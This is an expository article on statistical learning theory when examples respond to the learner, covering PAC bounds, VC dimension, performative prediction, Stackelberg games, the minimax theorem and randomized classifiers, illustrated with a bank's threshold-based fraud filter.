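# Learning when an adversary chooses the examples after seeing the learner's hypothesis

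## Learning from a fixed distribution, and what changes when the examples respond

Statistical learning theory studies how many examples a program needs before it can predict new ones well. Its standard results assume that all the examples, old and new, come from one probability distribution. The distribution can be unknown, but it must stay the same once the program is in use. This assumption is reasonable for recognising oak trees in photographs, because trees do not change in response to the program, but it is a bad one for filtering spam. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) recounts how spammers change their writing once a filter starts catching them. Applicants for credit or university places similarly change their finances and test scores in response to how they are assessed.

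The theory of the fixed case goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) added a definition of what it means for a class of rules to be learnable. Work on the responsive case is more recent. *Adversarial classification* (2018) traces the idea of treating a classifier and its opponent as two players in a game to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proposed a more general formalism, in which the examples shift in response to a prediction rule whether or not anyone means harm. "Adversary" usually means whoever or whatever chooses the examples in response to the learner, including people who only want a loan.

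### A fraud filter

Suppose a bank wants to stop fraudulent transfers using only the amount x of each transfer, in dollars. Each transfer has a label y, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest payment. A hypothesis is a rule that maps each input to a predicted label, and the hypothesis class H is the set of rules the bank is considering. Here H consists of the threshold rules h_a, where h_a flags a transfer as fraud when x is at least a.

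Suppose 90% of transfers are honest and spread evenly between $0 and $400, and the other 10% are fraudulent and spread evenly between $600 and $1,000. The bank does not know this distribution, D, but it has a training sample S of m labeled past transfers, each drawn independently from D.

The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expected loss L_D(h) is then the probability that h errs on a fresh transfer from D, and the training loss L_S(h) is the share of the sample on which h errs. The bank cares about L_D but can only compute L_S. The obvious approach is to choose a hypothesis with the lowest training loss, which is called empirical risk minimisation. A threshold of $350 would flag an eighth of the honest payments, giving an expected loss of 11.25%. Any threshold above $400 and up to $600 has an expected loss of zero.

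### The PAC guarantee

Valiant's criterion for successful learning now goes by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It has two tolerances. The error tolerance ε allows for kinds of transfer so rare that the sample may contain none of them, and the failure probability δ allows for a freakishly unrepresentative sample. A class H is PAC learnable if there are a learning algorithm A and a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every distribution D, a sample S of at least m(ε, δ) independent draws from D satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

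L_D(A(S)) ≤ min over h in H of L_D(h) + ε.

This is the agnostic version, which promises nothing about how the labels arise and so compares the learner with the best hypothesis in the class. In the realizable version some hypothesis in H makes no errors at all, the minimum is zero, and the learner has to get its loss below ε outright. The fraud filter is realizable as it stands. It would stop being so if a few honest customers made $800 transfers. (Valiant also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, a condition that the sample-size results below leave out.)

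The order of the quantifiers in the PAC guarantee matters. The algorithm and the sample size come first, and they have to work for every distribution D. D comes next, followed by the sample and then the hypothesis. Valiant describes the distribution as "determined arbitrarily by nature", so the guarantee already covers an adversary who picks the worst possible D, provided the adversary picks it before the learner has learned anything and doesn't change it afterward.

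For thresholds, the proof is short. The bank sets its threshold at the smallest fraudulent amount in its sample. That amount is at least $600, so the filter errs only on frauds between $600 and the threshold. The loss can exceed ε only if none of the m sampled transfers fell in the band of amounts that starts at $600 and extends just far enough to have probability ε. The chance of that is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), and so at most δ once m reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 300 transfers.

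Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, used the same argument for rectangles in the plane. Their example was learning what counts as a "medium build" from men's heights and weights. A rectangle has four sides, so the proof uses four bands of probability ε/4 each, and the sample size becomes (4/ε) ln(4/δ), or about 1,750 at the same tolerances.

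### VC dimension and sample sizes

The band argument depends on the geometry of the class, so a general theory needs a measure of how flexible a class is. The right measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written d. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them, some hypothesis in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

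Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A threshold of $400 flags a $500 transfer and a threshold of $600 lets it pass, so the class shatters that single amount. But no threshold flags a $300 transfer and passes a $500 one, so thresholds can't produce all four labellings of that pair, or of any other pair. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because an interval that contains two points also contains every point between them. Blumer and colleagues also give 2n for axis-parallel boxes in n dimensions and n + 1 for half-spaces. For convex polygons with any number of sides, the dimension is infinite.

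Their main theorem is that a class is learnable in the PAC sense, at a sample size that holds for every D, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The sample sizes, up to constant factors, are

(d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case, and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

Both bounds are tight for every class, as Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*. The extra factor of 1/ε comes from noise. In the realizable case, one misclassified example is enough to rule out a hypothesis, and a hypothesis with error rate ε misclassifies about one in every 1/ε draws. In the agnostic case, even the best hypothesis makes errors, so the learner has to tell apart two error rates that differ by ε. That takes on the order of 1/ε² draws, just as it does to detect a slight bias in a coin. At ε = 1%, the realizable case requires hundreds of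 transfers and the agnostic case tens of thousands.

These formulas are more useful for showing how the required sample size grows than for estimating the size itself. For the threshold problem, the explicit bound of Blumer and colleagues gives about 8,300 transfers, although the direct argument showed that 300 were enough.

That older bound also multiplied d by an extra factor of log(1/ε) in the realizable case. For some classes, every proper learner, meaning one that must output a hypothesis from H, needs this factor, according to the survey of earlier results in Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. The factor remained until Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it with an improper learner, which may output something outside H. This learner trains many hypotheses on overlapping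 parts of the sample and takes a majority vote, which can easily fall outside the class. For example, the majority vote of the intervals from 0 to 2, from 1 to 5 and from 4 to 6 gives two separate pieces, from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5, which together do not form an interval. Improper learning saves at most a logarithmic factor when the distribution is fixed.

### The step that breaks

Now the bank starts using its filter, which we will call a "model" once it is in use, and the fraudulent senders read the rule. A sample of 300 transfers contains about 30 frauds, the smallest of which will typically be around $613, so we use $613 as the threshold. Suppose a fraudulent sender will reduce a transfer by up to $100 if that gets it through, but beyond that the fraud isn't worth the trouble. The reduced transfers are still fraudulent, and honest customers don't change theirs. The table compares this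 threshold with three others that fit the same sample perfectly.

| Threshold | Errors in the sample | Loss on the old distribution | Loss once senders respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $550 | 0 | 0 | 1.25% |
| $600 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| $613 | 0 | 0.3% | 2.8% |

Neither the sample nor a million more transfers from D would give the bank a reason to prefer $500 to $600, even though one of these filters stops all the fraud and the other misses a quarter of it.

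To see which step of the theory fails, write D(h) for the distribution of examples that follows when h is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call the function D(·) a distribution map, and they locate the difference from ordinary supervised learning in the fact that the distribution is no longer "fixed and external to the prediction problem". The standard argument for empirical risk minimisation runs as follows. When d is finite and the sample is large enough, training loss and expected loss differ by at most ε/2 for every hypothesis in the class at once. Let ĥ be the hypothesis with the lowest training loss and h* the one with the lowest expected loss. Then

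L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(h*) + ε/2 ≤ L_D(h*) + ε.

All of this remains true when the senders respond, but the bank now incurs a different loss, L_D(ĥ)(ĥ), which is the loss of ĥ on the distribution that ĥ itself provokes. No inequality in the chain connects that loss to the training average L_S(ĥ). The training average estimates loss on the old distribution, and more data only makes that estimate more precise.

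The problem is that the distribution now depends on ĥ. The dependence of ĥ on the sample is harmless, because the bound holds for all hypotheses at once, including the one the learner chooses. The band argument fails for the same reason. It showed that frauds between $600 and $613 are rare under D, but a sender who has read the rule has an incentive to make them common.

When the examples respond to the learner's hypothesis, there is no new distribution to sample until the learner has chosen a hypothesis, as Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) point out in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*. The learner therefore can't collect data from the new distribution beforehand and train on it, as is done when possible in domain adaptation, where training and test distributions differ. The bank can wait and retrain. With the $613 filter in use, it would see a cluster of frauds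 at $612 and none below $600. A threshold of $600 would catch them all, but once the bank put it into use, the senders would cut their amounts to $599.

Defining success now requires choosing what to compare the learner with, a choice that doesn't arise when the distribution is fixed. Kirev and colleagues judge every hypothesis on the distribution it would provoke, and ask the learner to come within ε of the best. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, keep the distribution that the learner's own hypothesis provoked and ask how much better another hypothesis would have done there. The two measures can disagree. Suppose senders could trim by any amount. All the fraud would then slip under whatever threshold the bank chose, so no threshold would get below a loss of 10%, and the $613 filter would be as good as possible by Kirev and colleagues' measure.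 Rodemann and colleagues' measure would rate it ten percentage points worse than a $600 filter, which would have caught all the fraud that the $613 filter let through. Which comparison is more useful probably depends on whether the bank could ever switch filters without the senders noticing.

### Terms from repeated play and from games

Some work on responsive examples assumes no distribution. Examples arrive one at a time, and the learner can change its hypothesis as it goes. An adversary can then force many errors, so the usual measure is regret, which is the learner's total loss over T examples minus the total loss of the best single hypothesis in H on the same examples. If the bank's filter makes 60 errors on a thousand transfers and the best fixed threshold would have made 45, its regret is 15. The learner is learning about the class if regret grows more slowly than T (Krishnamurthy,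 2017, *Lecture 14*). In this setting, the Littlestone dimension replaces the VC dimension. Regret doesn't account for the different transfers the senders would have sent if the bank had used that fixed threshold.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The fraud filter is nearly zero-sum, but the bank also loses when it blocks an honest customer, and the fraudster gains nothing from that. Interactions with loan and university applicants are even further from zero-sum. Haghtalab's *Learning and Incentives* treats such cases as general-sum games, where people manipulate their data to get a favourable outcome and not necessarily to hurt anyone.

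A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's possible actions, from which the player draws one. A learner's mixed strategy is a mixture of hypotheses. For example, a bank that uses a threshold of $500 on a random half of all transfers and $600 on the rest will flag a $550 transfer with probability one half. In the same way, *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) turns any mixed strategy over classifiers into a single random classifier that assigns each input a probability.

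A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that neither can do better by changing only their own. Suppose the bank has the staff to check either card payments or wire transfers on a given day, but not both, and a fraudster must pick one of the two. If the bank always checks cards, the fraudster uses wires. The bank then does better by checking wires, which sends the fraudster back to cards, so there is no equilibrium without randomness. If both sides choose by flipping a fair coin, they are in equilibrium, and the bank stops half the fraud. If the bank instead checks cards on 60% of days, a fraudster who learns this always uses wires and gets through 60% of the time.

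A fraudster who knows that the bank flips a coin can still succeed at most half the time. But if the fraudster sees how the coin landed before choosing, the bank stops nothing. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which it makes no difference who commits to a mixed strategy first, but it doesn't apply when one player sees the other's actual draw before choosing.

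## Writing the problem down as a game

In May 2017, Ryan Carey posted a short formal model of the problem on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. The post, *Equilibria in adversarial supervised learning*, credits the idea to Jessica Taylor. It describes the learner's situation with six objects, (X, Y, W, g, f, ℓ):

- X is the set of possible inputs. For the fraud filter, these are amounts from $0 to $1,000.
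- Y is the set of labels, here 1 for fraud and 0 for honest.
- W is the set of hypotheses open to the learner, each written as a list of numbers. The bank needs only one number, its threshold.
- g is the labelling rule, which gives the probability of each label for each input. A $300 transfer is certainly honest and a $550 one certainly fraudulent.
- f is the adversary, a function from hypotheses to distributions over X. At a threshold of $550, f leaves the honest amounts alone and moves every fraud that started between $600 and $650 to $549.
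- ℓ is the loss, which depends on the input, the label and the hypothesis.

The learner chooses a hypothesis w. An input x is then drawn from f(w), its label y is drawn from g(x), and the learner incurs the loss ℓ(x, y, w). The learner aims for a low expected loss. Drawing x and then y this way produces the distribution D(w), so f and g together make up the distribution map.

The post also requires W to be closed, bounded and convex, f and g to be continuous, and the loss to be convex in w. The post uses these conditions to prove that some hypothesis is the best fit to the distribution it induces, but the game makes sense without them. The fraud filter violates the last condition, because its loss on an $800 fraud jumps from 0 to 1 as the threshold passes $800, and no convex function does that. Carey describes f as favouring examples that give the hypothesis difficulty, but the definition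 also allows an f that makes the learner's job easier.

Because g is fixed, this adversary picks inputs but not labels, and some problems don't fit that restriction. Suppose the senders would trim by up to $250 instead of $100. At a threshold of $400, some frauds would arrive as $399 transfers, an amount that honest customers also send. At a threshold of $600, they would arrive at $599, and every $399 transfer would be honest. The probability that a $399 transfer is fraudulent then depends on the filter, which no fixed g can express. Letting f produce inputs and labels together solves this.

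### Who moves first

In Carey's model the learner moves first and the adversary reacts. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued that a firm can gain by committing to a production quantity before its competitor chooses one. The player who commits first is the leader and the other is the follower. If both players choose at the same time, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium.

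The two can lead to different hypotheses. Suppose the bank can run a lenient filter or a strict one, and a fraud ring decides whether to attack. The strict filter blocks some honest payments, which costs the bank $30,000 a week. The ring spends $40,000 a week to attack, and steals $50,000 if the filter is lenient or $25,000 if it is strict.

| | Ring attacks | Ring stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | Bank loses $50,000, ring gains $10,000 | Neither loses anything |
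| Strict filter | Bank loses $55,000, ring loses $15,000 | Bank loses $30,000 |

If the bank and the ring choose at the same time, the bank should run the lenient filter, which is cheaper for it whatever the ring does. The ring can work this out, so it attacks, and the bank loses $50,000 a week. But if the bank commits to the strict filter and the ring can see this, the ring stays away and the bank loses only $30,000. Mehta's *Stackelberg Eq. & Nash Bargaining* gives a two-by-two game with the same structure, in which commitment raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2.

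In the notation of the distribution map, the strict filter is the *optimal model*, the w that minimises L_D(w)(w). The lenient filter is a *stable model*, a w* that minimises L_D(w*)(w) over all w in W. It is the best fit to data that include the attack caused by its own use.

Commitment is hard because once the ring has gone away, the bank could save $30,000 a week by quietly switching to the lenient filter. A ring that expects this will attack. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) emphasises that a Stackelberg leader cannot backtrack.

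The bank can do better still by committing to a mixture. If it runs the strict filter on a random 40% of days, the ring's expected profit from attacking is zero. At slightly more than 40%, the ring stays away, and the bank loses just over $12,000 a week. If the ring can see which filter the bank is using each day before deciding whether to attack, it attacks on the lenient days, and the bank's losses rise back to about $42,000.

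A leader who can commit to a mixture always does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* gives a short proof of a more general result by von Stengel and Zamir, which also covers equilibria where the players act on shared signals. A leader who commits to a single action can do worse than in equilibrium, as the bank's choice between checking cards and checking wires showed.

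The learner can also be the follower. *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024) gives the example of data poisoning, where attackers tamper with the data before the learner trains on it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers should write emails that beat it. If the provider retrains every few hours and the spammers adapt weekly, they should plan for the filter that will exist after retraining, which makes them the leaders. Ride-hailing drivers have similarly logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and logged back on.

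Zrnic and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, the side that updates more slowly ends up at the equilibrium where it leads. They also give a logistic regression example in which both sides prefer that the learner follow. The bank facing the fraud ring is not in that position, because if it re-optimised every day, the ring could count on it to answer an attack with the lenient filter.

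### From spam filters to prediction games

*Adversarial classification* (Dalvi and colleagues, 2004) set up a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary can alter only malicious examples. Each feature it changes has a cost, and it gains if the altered example gets through, so it looks for the lowest-cost change that works and makes it if the cost is below the gain. Our fraudulent senders follow this rule, and getting through is worth $100 of trimming to them. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) describes the 2004 game as zero-sum, but Dalvi and colleagues gave each player separate utilities and costs.

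They also explained that existing methods for drifting data were not enough, because those methods allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier. Finding a Nash equilibrium looked intractable in general, so they mostly studied one move by each player, in which Adversary makes its best response to an ordinary filter and Classifier then makes its best response to that. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, object that each player adapts only once. This is a serious limitation, for the same reason that retraining the $613 filter once would not help the bank.

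Two later papers let the players anticipate each other. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012), the learner and a "data generator" move simultaneously. The data generator represents all email senders, honest and abusive, and incurs a penalty for shifting the data away from the training distribution. Much of the paper concerns the conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. If there are two equilibria and each player follows a different one, both can do arbitrarily badly. The paper also replaces an earlier uniqueness theorem in which Kanzow found a flaw.

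Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, make the learner the leader. For each w, let R(w) be the set of responses that are cheapest for the data generator. The learner chooses

w* = the w that minimises the maximum, over r in R(w), of the learner's cost when it plays w and the data generator plays r.

The maximum matters only when the data generator has several equally good responses, in which case the learner prepares for the one that is worst for it. Nested optimisation problems are hard to solve, even when everything is linear. Brückner and Scheffer make theirs manageable by penalising the data generator for the squared distance it moves each example. The best response then shifts each example along the filter's weight vector, and a formula for the size of the shift replaces the inner problem.

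They recommend that the learner play a Nash equilibrium only if the adversary is rational, the equilibrium is unique, and the adversary knows nothing about the chosen model before acting. An adversary who can probe the filter violates the last condition. However, Brückner and colleagues call it pessimistic to assume the adversary has full information, because email providers and card companies don't publish their defences in full.

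Comparing what each mistake would cost can settle some of this disagreement. If the bank runs the strict filter on 40% of days and the ring never notices, the ring attacks anyway and the bank loses $52,000 a week instead of $50,000. If the ring does notice, a little extra strictness saves the bank almost $38,000. In this example, the bank should act as the leader even if it thinks the ring is probably not watching.

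### What the adversary sees

The simplest assumption is that the adversary fully knows the hypothesis, but Lowd and Meek call this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They study how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to evade it, and give efficient methods for reverse engineering linear classifiers, so hiding the hypothesis may only delay the attack.

Senders can sometimes get frauds past the filter knowing only the learning algorithm. Suppose they know that the bank sets its threshold at the smallest fraudulent amount in its sample, but have not seen the sample. They also know that no fraud used to be below $600, so the threshold must be at least $600 and a $599 transfer will always get through. They can reduce any fraud that started below $700 to $599. Frauds making up at least 2.5% of all transfers therefore get past the $613 filter, compared with 2.8% when the senders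 know the exact threshold.

The learner may also be able to choose what to reveal. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the learner announces a set of hypotheses that includes the one in use, and people act on what they then believe. The best announcement never does worse than full disclosure, because the learner can announce a set with only one member, though a badly chosen announcement could still do harm. In one of the paper's examples, naming two candidates instead of one raises the learner's utility from 2/3 to 1.

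### What the adversary may change, and what it wants

An adversary might change inputs, labels or both. A fraudulent sender who lowers the amount of a transfer changes the input, while a customer who reports a genuine payment as fraud changes the label. If the adversary can set labels freely, there may be no accurate hypothesis, and the problem becomes agnostic.

Limits on the attacker's inputs also vary. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) distinguishes attackers who choose their starting example from those who must take one from the data distribution. It also distinguishes attackers who can make only changes that a human can't detect, those who can make any change that preserves the content, and those who can submit any input that looks real.

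The adversary's goal matters as much as its powers. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) recommends writing down a set of actions and a cost function for each side, and warns that the two costs need not be opposites. For example, a face recognition system makes an error whenever it mistakes an intruder for someone else, but the intruder benefits only if that person has access.

Preparing for a worst-case adversary can increase the bank's loss against the real senders. Suppose the senders will trim by up to $150. If only fraudulent senders alter their transfers, a threshold of $450 makes no errors, since no fraud can get below it and no honest payment reaches it. Now suppose the bank prepares for an adversary that can move any transfer by $150 in either direction and only wants to cause errors. It could push honest payments of $300 or more up to the $450 threshold, for a loss of 22.5%. The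 bank's best choice is then $550, with a worst-case loss of 2.5%. But $550 also has a loss of 2.5% against the real senders, because they can trim frauds that started below $700 to less than $550.

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) make this criticism of adversarial training, the practice of training a model on inputs altered to make it fail. They propose listing the incentives an opponent might plausibly have and defending against opponents with any of them. This seems like a sensible compromise when the learner has some idea of the opponent's motives, though the protection depends on the list including the opponent's actual incentives. Vorobeychik writes in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that research on malicious tampering and on strategic classification, where people adjust their data to get a better decision, share essentially the same core structure, even though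 the motives differ.

### Rounds and feedback

With a single round, the learner has to choose well before it sees any response, but over many rounds it can learn from its mistakes, so it makes sense to count them. *Quantum Learning Theory Beyond Batch Binary Classification* (Mohan and Tewari, 2023) describes the standard protocol. In each of T rounds, the adversary supplies an input, the learner predicts its label, the adversary reveals the true label, and the learner incurs a loss of 1 if it was wrong. Here the learner can pick its hypothesis for the round after seeing the input, but the adversary can use everything that happened in earlier rounds. The paper also studies a version where the adversary supplies a distribution each round instead of a single input.

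The last modelling question is what the learner observes. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* points out that earlier work mostly assumed the learner knows the other side's utilities, or at least has a prior over them. The paper instead studies a learner who sees only how people respond.

The bank can work out a new threshold from the senders' responses to the $613 filter alone, as long as the senders' limit is the same for everyone and doesn't change with the threshold. With that filter in use, frauds that started between $613 and $713 arrive at $612, so the filter flags nothing in that range. The width of the gap is the senders' $100 limit. Subtracting it from $613, the smallest fraud in the original sample, gives a threshold of $513, which lets through only 0.3% of transfers.

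Different answers to these questions lead to different models:

| What the adversary does | Model |
|---|---|
| Shows the learner an input that its current hypothesis gets wrong, round after round | Counterexamples |
| Chooses both the input and the label in each round, knowing the earlier rounds | Regret |
| Picks one of k fixed distributions after the learner commits | k distributions |
| Alters each input within a set limit in order to cause an error | Bounded alteration |
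| Changes its own input when the benefit to itself exceeds the cost | Self-interested response |
| Shifts the distribution according to a rule the learner doesn't know | Unknown response |
| Supplies any test inputs it likes, while the learner may decline to predict | Arbitrary inputs |

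## Why training on a distribution fixed in advance fails

Training on a fixed distribution of frauds can fail even if the bank has unlimited data and has correctly identified the hardest distribution. The bank might collect the most difficult frauds it can find or invent and choose the filter that does best on them, hoping to turn its game back into ordinary learning. Haghtalab calls one version of this plan, adding examples of misuse to a dataset, an "inherent failure mode of safety".

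### The order of the quantifiers

Take a hypothesis class H, a set of distributions that the adversary can choose from, and some level of loss c. Compare two statements:

1. For every distribution D, there is an h in H with L_D(h) ≤ c.
2. There is an h in H such that, for every distribution D, L_D(h) ≤ c.

Ordinary training relies on the first statement, because the learner looks for an h that suits a D that is already fixed. The learner needs the second statement when an adversary responds to the hypothesis, because a single h then has to do well on everything the adversary might choose. The second statement implies the first, but the first does not imply the second.

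The smallest c that makes the first statement true is the maximum over D of the minimum over h of L_D(h), or "max-min" for short. The smallest c that makes the second true is the "min-max", the lowest worst-case loss that any hypothesis in H achieves. Max-min is never larger than min-max. To prove this, take any distribution D' and any hypothesis h'. Then

min over h of L_D'(h) ≤ L_D'(h') ≤ max over D of L_D(h').

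Because the left side doesn't depend on h' and the right side doesn't depend on D', the inequality still holds when we choose the D' that maximizes the left side and the h' that minimizes the right side.

A player in a zero-sum game never does worse by moving second than by moving first. The bank gained by committing first against the fraud ring, but that game was not zero-sum. The duality gap is the difference between the min-max and max-min values.

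### Two filters and two kinds of fraud

Suppose the bank has two filters, h1 and h2, and fraudsters can send two kinds of fraud, A and B. The loss is the share of fraud that gets through.

| | Fraud of kind A | Fraud of kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter h1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Filter h2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the fraudsters commit to one kind first, the bank uses h1 against A and h2 against B, and loses at most 0.2. If the bank commits to one filter first, the fraudsters answer h1 with B and h2 with A. The best single filter is then h2, with a worst-case loss of 0.6, so the duality gap is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

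Mixtures close this gap. Suppose the bank uses h1 with probability p and h2 otherwise. Its expected loss is

- on A: 0.1p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.5p
- on B: 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

Increasing p lowers the loss against A and raises it against B, so the worst-case loss is lowest where the two losses are equal, at p = 1/3. The bank then loses 0.433 whatever the fraudsters send.

The fraudsters can also mix the two kinds of fraud. If a share q of their fraud is of kind A, filter h1 loses 0.9 − 0.8q and h2 loses 0.2 + 0.4q. The bank would use whichever filter loses less, so the fraudsters do best by making the two losses equal, at q = 7/12, where both are 0.433. This mix of 7/12 A and 5/12 B is the least favourable distribution, the one on which the best achievable loss is highest. Since no filter or mixture of filters gets below 0.433 on it, the bank can't guarantee a lower loss than its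 one-third mixture does.

### The minimax theorem

The two calculations gave the same number because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write L_D(p) for the expected loss on D of a hypothesis drawn from the mixture p. If there are finitely many hypotheses and finitely many distributions, then

min over p of max over D of L_D(p) = max over q of min over h of L_q(h),

where p ranges over mixtures of the hypotheses and q over mixes of the distributions.

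Haghtalab presents a proof by Freund and Schapire that uses repeated play. In each of T rounds, the learner picks a mixture and the adversary then picks the worst distribution for that mixture. For any finite class, the learner can use an algorithm whose average regret, r, shrinks to zero as T grows. The learner's average loss is at least the min-max, because the adversary can force at least that much loss in every round. It is also at most r more than the loss of the best single hypothesis on the average of the distributions played, and that loss can't exceed the max-min. So the min-max is at most r above the max-min. Since r can be made as small as we like and the max-min never exceeds the min-max, the two are equal.

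The proof also gives the learner a way to find a good mixture. The average of the mixtures the learner played over the T rounds has a worst-case loss within r of the best possible.

The theorem can fail when the sets are infinite. Suppose every transfer is fraudulent, amounts can be arbitrarily small fractions of a cent, and the bank can set any threshold above zero. A sender can respond to any mixture of thresholds with an amount so small that it almost certainly gets through, and the bank can respond to any mixture of amounts with a threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. Min-max is therefore 1 and max-min is 0. If the smallest transfer is one cent, both are 0, because a one-cent threshold catches everything.

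Haghtalab reports that, in games where each loss is 0 or 1, the theorem fails if and only if an infinite list of hypotheses and an infinite list of examples form a triangular pattern of errors (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021). Thresholds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on form this pattern with transfers of the same amounts. A finite Littlestone dimension rules this pattern out.

### What the hardest distribution leaves out

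Now suppose the bank works out the least favourable distribution and trains on it. Both filters and every mixture of them have a loss of 0.433 on this distribution, so the training loss gives the bank no reason to prefer the one-third mixture to h1 alone. In a finite sample, one filter will look slightly better by chance, and empirical risk minimisation returns that one. If it returns h1, the fraudsters switch to B and the bank loses 0.9, more than twice the loss it measured in training. If it returns h2, they switch to A and the bank loses 0.6.

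Changing the proportions of A and B in the training data doesn't help. The bank gets h1 if more than 7/12 of the data is A and h2 if less is, so its worst-case loss is never below 0.6. To find the one-third mixture, the bank has to know how each filter does on A and on B separately, but training on the pooled data uses only each filter's average loss.

Even when a hardest fixed distribution exists, a learner trained on it may not learn what to play. The distribution does give a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the bank has found a mixture with a worst-case loss of 0.45, this bound means it can improve by at most 0.017.

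### When the adversary sees the draw

The guarantee of 0.433 allows the fraudsters to know that the bank uses h1 a third of the time. But they have to choose what to send before the bank draws a filter. If they see the draw first, they answer h1 with B and h2 with A, and the expected loss is

0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.3p.

This is at least 0.6 for every p. The one-third mixture now loses 0.7, and the bank would do better to always use h2.

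| Order of play | Loss when both sides play well |
|---|---|
| Fraudsters commit to A or B, then the bank chooses | 0.2 |
| Fraudsters commit to a mix of A and B, then the bank chooses | 0.433 |
| Bank commits to a mixture, fraudsters respond to it, then the bank draws | 0.433 |
| Bank draws a filter, then the fraudsters respond to it | 0.6 |

How often the bank draws a filter therefore matters. If it keeps the same filter for a month, the fraudsters have time to find out which one it is, but if it draws again for every transfer, what they learned from the last transfer doesn't tell them which filter comes next.

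### Adversaries who alter inputs

The same pattern appears with classifiers whose inputs an adversary can alter slightly, for example by changing the pixels of an image. Here the adversary chooses a distribution by choosing how to alter each example. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that this game has no equilibrium in which both sides avoid randomising. The theorem assumes that there are two labels and that both can occur anywhere in the input space. It also assumes that the adversary can move each input by at most a fixed distance and incurs a small penalty, based on either how many examples it moves or how far it moves them.

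An adversary who is penalized for changing examples moves a +1 example only if the move takes it out of the region that the classifier labels +1. The adversary leaves alone the −1 examples in that region, because the classifier already gets them wrong. After the attack, the strip just inside the region's boundary contains only −1 examples, so the best classifier for the attacked data labels the strip −1. This moves the boundary, and the adversary then has a better attack than the old one.

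It follows that when neither side randomises, max-min is strictly below min-max in this game. An attack designed to work against every classifier is always weaker than one designed for the classifier in use, so testing on a fixed set of altered examples can make a classifier look safer than it is.

The result depends on the penalty. Pinot and colleagues show that an adversary who faces no penalty may push every example toward the boundary, even when this achieves nothing, and the best boundary may then stay where it was. They call this equilibrium trivial. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that such an equilibrium always exists for two labels when changes carry no penalty and the learner can use essentially any decision region in Euclidean space. For fraud, the penalty seems more realistic, because a sender who reduces a transfer gives up money.

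Pinot and colleagues also show how to improve on any single classifier in their game. They start with a classifier h1, find the best attack on it, and train a second classifier h2 on the attacked data. A mixture that uses h1 most of the time and h2 otherwise has a strictly lower worst-case loss than h1 alone. In their small illustration, 8 attacks succeed against the original classifier, 7 succeed after adversarial training, and an average of 6.5 succeed against an even mixture. They measured much larger gains on image classifiers, but these did not hold up when Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, used an attack better suited to mixtures.

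*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets the adversary randomise as well. It starts with a simple case on a line. Half the examples are at 0, with the label −1. The other half have the label +1 and are split evenly between the points −1 and 1. The adversary can move each example by at most 1. The classifier f1 predicts +1 to the left of −1/2, and f2 predicts +1 to the right of 1/2.

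Under attack, either classifier alone gets every example wrong. If the learner flips a coin to choose between them, it gets the examples at 0 right half the time, because the adversary has to move an example left to fool f1 and right to fool f2, and can't do both. The learner's loss falls from 1 to 3/4. The adversary has to flip a coin too, because if it always moved these examples to the right, the learner could switch to f1 and reduce its loss to 1/2.

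When both sides flip coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Training against the adversary's equilibrium strategy causes the same problem as training on the bank's least favourable distribution. Each classifier has a loss of 3/4 on the attacked data, so a learner trained on that data may return f1, whose loss rises to 1 once the adversary adapts.

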